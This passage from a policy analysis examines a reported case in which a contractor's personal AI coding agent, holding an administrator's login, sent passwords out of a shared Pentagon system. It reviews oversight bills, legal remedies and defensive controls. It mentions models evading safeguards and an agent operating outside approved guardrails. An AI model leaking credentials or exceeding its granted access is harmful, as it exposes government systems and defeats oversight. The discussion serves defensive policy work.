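The bipartisan Senate bill came to light on 8 October, three weeks before the article. As Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes it, the bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to:

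- Disclose their security practices, who can access their models, and any past cases of models evading safeguards or acting unprompted.
- Confirm at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate.
- Report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), within 72 hours of discovery.
- Report serious flaws or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

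The bill would probably have changed little in the Accenture case. Accenture's contracts are large enough to meet the bill's threshold, but the bill is aimed at companies that sell the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, to the Pentagon. An earlier bill published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) covered only a company that "develops or provides" such a model to the department. If the new bill's other conditions are similar, it would not cover a contractor whose employee brings in an outside model. Even if Anthropic were covered, the company would have to notice that one personal account among many was working on a Pentagon system.

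An older proposal would fit the case better. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a programme through which department and contractor staff could report AI incidents, including an AI system operating "outside approved guardrails". An unapproved agent with an administrator's login would seem to qualify. Under such a programme, an employee worried about a colleague's agent could have told the Pentagon directly instead of relying on Accenture's managers to pass on the warning.

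Three other pieces of October news have a weaker connection to the incident. On 7 October, Edwards (2026) reported in *Nathaniel Parker Joins Accenture Federal Services as CISO* that the company's government business had a new chief information security officer. Nothing links the appointment to the incident, but he could tighten the company's rules on agents. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reported a Government Accountability Office finding that the office overseeing responsible military AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, covered a memo on the "ideological neutrality" of the AI that the department buys. The memo has no bearing on who may connect an agent.

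The senior minority members of two House committees sent a letter about the president's use of AI to inform military operations. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they requested a closed briefing on matters including supplier contracts and cybersecurity safeguards. News of the letter appeared on the same day as WIRED's article, so it is easy to mistake for a response to the Accenture case. Members could raise the case at such a briefing, but the public would not necessarily find out.

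Two measures followed the article: the search for a new identity system, which began on 6 November, and a training requirement, which Mark Gorak, a senior official in the Pentagon's technology office, described on 17 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that every cybersecurity role will now require AI training. Vincent links the change to adversaries' growing use of AI in cyberattacks and to a staff shortage, and does not mention Accenture.

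Better training might help an analyst recognise an agent's traffic, or an administrator understand that a file the agent reads is sent outside the organisation. It would do less to stop someone who knows the rules but is in a hurry. It could even increase demand for agents. Gorak said that job candidates will take 30-minute practical tests that they can't finish without AI, and people hired that way will probably expect to use it at work.

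### What the government could do if the account were proved

The government could act against the company, the employee or both. Each option has its own legal test, and proof that an agent sent out passwords would not satisfy all of them.

| Option | Legal test | Main difficulty in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End the contract for default | The company failed to perform or broke another important term, usually after a chance to correct it | The company may already have fixed the problem |
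| End the contract for convenience | Ending it serves the government's interest | The government pays for work already done and loses the team |
| Suspension | Adequate evidence of serious misconduct, and an immediate need to protect the government | It is temporary, while an investigation or court case continues |
| Debarment | Serious misconduct is more likely than not, and the company is not responsible enough to trust with contracts now | The company can show that it has improved |
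| False Claims Act | The company knowingly made a false claim for payment, and the falsehood was material to the decision to pay | A leak is not a claim for payment |
| Loss of a clearance | Access to secrets is not "clearly consistent" with national security | The employee apparently meant to get work done faster |
| Loss of certification | The company lacks the security status that a contract requires | The programme covers contractors' systems, not the government's |

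The mildest remedies are probably the most likely. The Pentagon could remove the employee and keep the company, as the FBI apparently did after the missed patch. It could also give Accenture a poor performance rating, which other agencies would see when the company bids for work.

Debarment would hurt Accenture far more, because it normally applies across the government and can last three years. It is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company. An official can attribute an employee's misconduct to the employer if it happened in the course of the job, but would also consider whether managers cooperated and fixed the cause. One employee's shortcut would probably not justify debarment, but the case would be much stronger if managers knew that passwords had leaked and hid it.

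Liability under the False Claims Act also depends on what the company knew. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake. Suppose managers at the employer of Dana Reyes, the invented administrator, learn that Dana's agent has been sending out protected data. They leave it running and then bill the Pentagon while stating that the company meets the Pentagon's security terms. The bill could be a false claim even if no hacker used the data. It probably would not be one if the managers knew nothing about what the agent was doing.

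Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. In March 2025 the Massachusetts defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the act. According to the Justice Department, the company had scored its security controls at 104 in 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it did not update the figure until June 2023, after a subpoena. The settlement concerned missing protections and a misleading score, not stolen data. A case against Accenture would also need evidence of a false statement.

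A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case and received $851,000. Such suits are filed under seal and often stay sealed for more than a year, so one about the Pentagon agent could exist without the public knowing.

The simplest penalty for the employee would be losing access to the system, since the office that runs it can close the account. A decision about the employee's security clearance involves a broader judgement of the person. Under the national guidelines issued in 2017, unauthorised use of information technology counts against a clearance holder, but allowance is made for minor misuse meant only to help the organisation work efficiently, and for an honest mistake that the person promptly reported. Giving a personal agent an administrator's login for two months would be hard to call minor, though the employee's motive would still help their case.

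Certification would matter least for now. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme requires a company to hold the status that its contract specifies, and a senior official must affirm each year that the company still meets the requirements. A false affirmation could support a False Claims Act case. But the Pentagon suspended the programme's next phase in July, and even a perfect score for Accenture's laptops would not measure the security of a server that the government ran.

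### Whether to ban personal accounts or replace them

Penalties come after a leak. The argument over prevention is about whether the Pentagon should simply block personal AI accounts or first give staff something better. The case for blocking them outright goes like this:

1. A personal account sends government data to a company with no government contract covering it.
2. One user's mistake can expose a system that several agencies share.
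3. The department can block such accounts on its networks.
4. The exposure it avoids is worth more than the work it slows down.

The case against relying on a ban starts from how staff behave:

1. Coding agents save enough time that many staff want one.
2. If no approved agent can do the job, some of them will use a personal one anyway.
3. People hide what their employer forbids, so defenders find out about leaks later.
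4. A good approved agent would draw most of these users away from personal accounts.

Surveys strongly support the claim that people break the rules. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study, and almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. The software company Software AG surveyed 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Germany in 2024. Half used AI tools that their employer had not provided, and 46% said they would not give them up even under a ban.

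Software AG's results give less support to the claim that a good approved tool would solve the problem. In its survey, 33% of the workers said they used their own tools because their IT department didn't offer what they needed, while 53% said they preferred their independence. An approved agent would appeal more to the first group than to the second. These surveys also mostly covered ordinary office work, before coding agents became common. Staff with clearances on a monitored network may be more careful than the workers surveyed.

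The surveys mainly measure how people respond to written bans, not technical blocks. Someone who can't open a chatbot at work can type the question into a phone, but a coding agent is harder to move because it needs a live connection to the code and servers it works on. If the Pentagon's gateways blocked connections from personal accounts, an administrator would have to copy files out or find another route into the system, which takes more effort and is harder to excuse as a harmless shortcut. The block would also have to cover contractors' laptops, or administrators would run the agent there instead.

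The two arguments therefore conflict less than they appear to, since one supports blocking personal accounts and the other shows that a ban alone will not remove the reason people use them. The practical disagreement is about what should happen while staff wait for an approved tool. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that OpenAI's product won approval for unclassified work only after months of security testing. For a system that several intelligence agencies share, a few months of slower coding seems better than the risk of an unapproved agent with an administrator's login. The department has more reason to let staff experiment on a test computer with no protected data.

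### Controls that address both concerns

An approved agent can still leak passwords if it has the same freedom as a personal one. The department would need to limit what the agent can reach without making the agent so awkward to use that staff go back to their personal accounts.

| Control | What it would do with Dana's agent | Cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrally managed settings | Switch off the riskiest permission modes and allow only approved connectors | Works only on computers that the organisation manages |
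| A separate agent identity | Put the agent's own name in the logs and limit it to test servers and one repository | Somebody has to set, review and remove each agent's rights |
| Short-lived credentials | Make a stolen key useless after, say, an hour | Long jobs need automatic renewal, and the renewal service becomes a target |
| Approved destinations | Refuse the connection to the outside service that checks settings files | Staff wait for new sites, and an approved site can have flaws of its own |
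| Official accounts only | Let the agent reach Anthropic through the employer's account but not through Dana's | The gateway has to decrypt traffic, and the AI company has to support the check |

A list of approved destinations would have been the best barrier to the transfer that WIRED described. The agent could still send a password to a site on the list, so short-lived credentials are also useful. If Dana's year-long key leaks on day 30, a thief can use it for another 335 days unless somebody cancels it. A thief could use a one-hour credential for an hour at most, though that may be long enough to create a second account.

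With a separate identity for each agent, defenders could have searched for every agent on the network and asked who had approved each one. That would have made two months without detection less likely, though it would not have blocked the transfer.

All of these controls need people to run them, and the Pentagon doesn't have enough. Gorak put the shortage at 24,000 in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. A developer who has to wait three weeks for an overworked office to approve one website will be tempted to go back to a personal account. The department could have the office answer routine requests within a day and grant access that expires when the project ends, so that no one has to remember to withdraw it.
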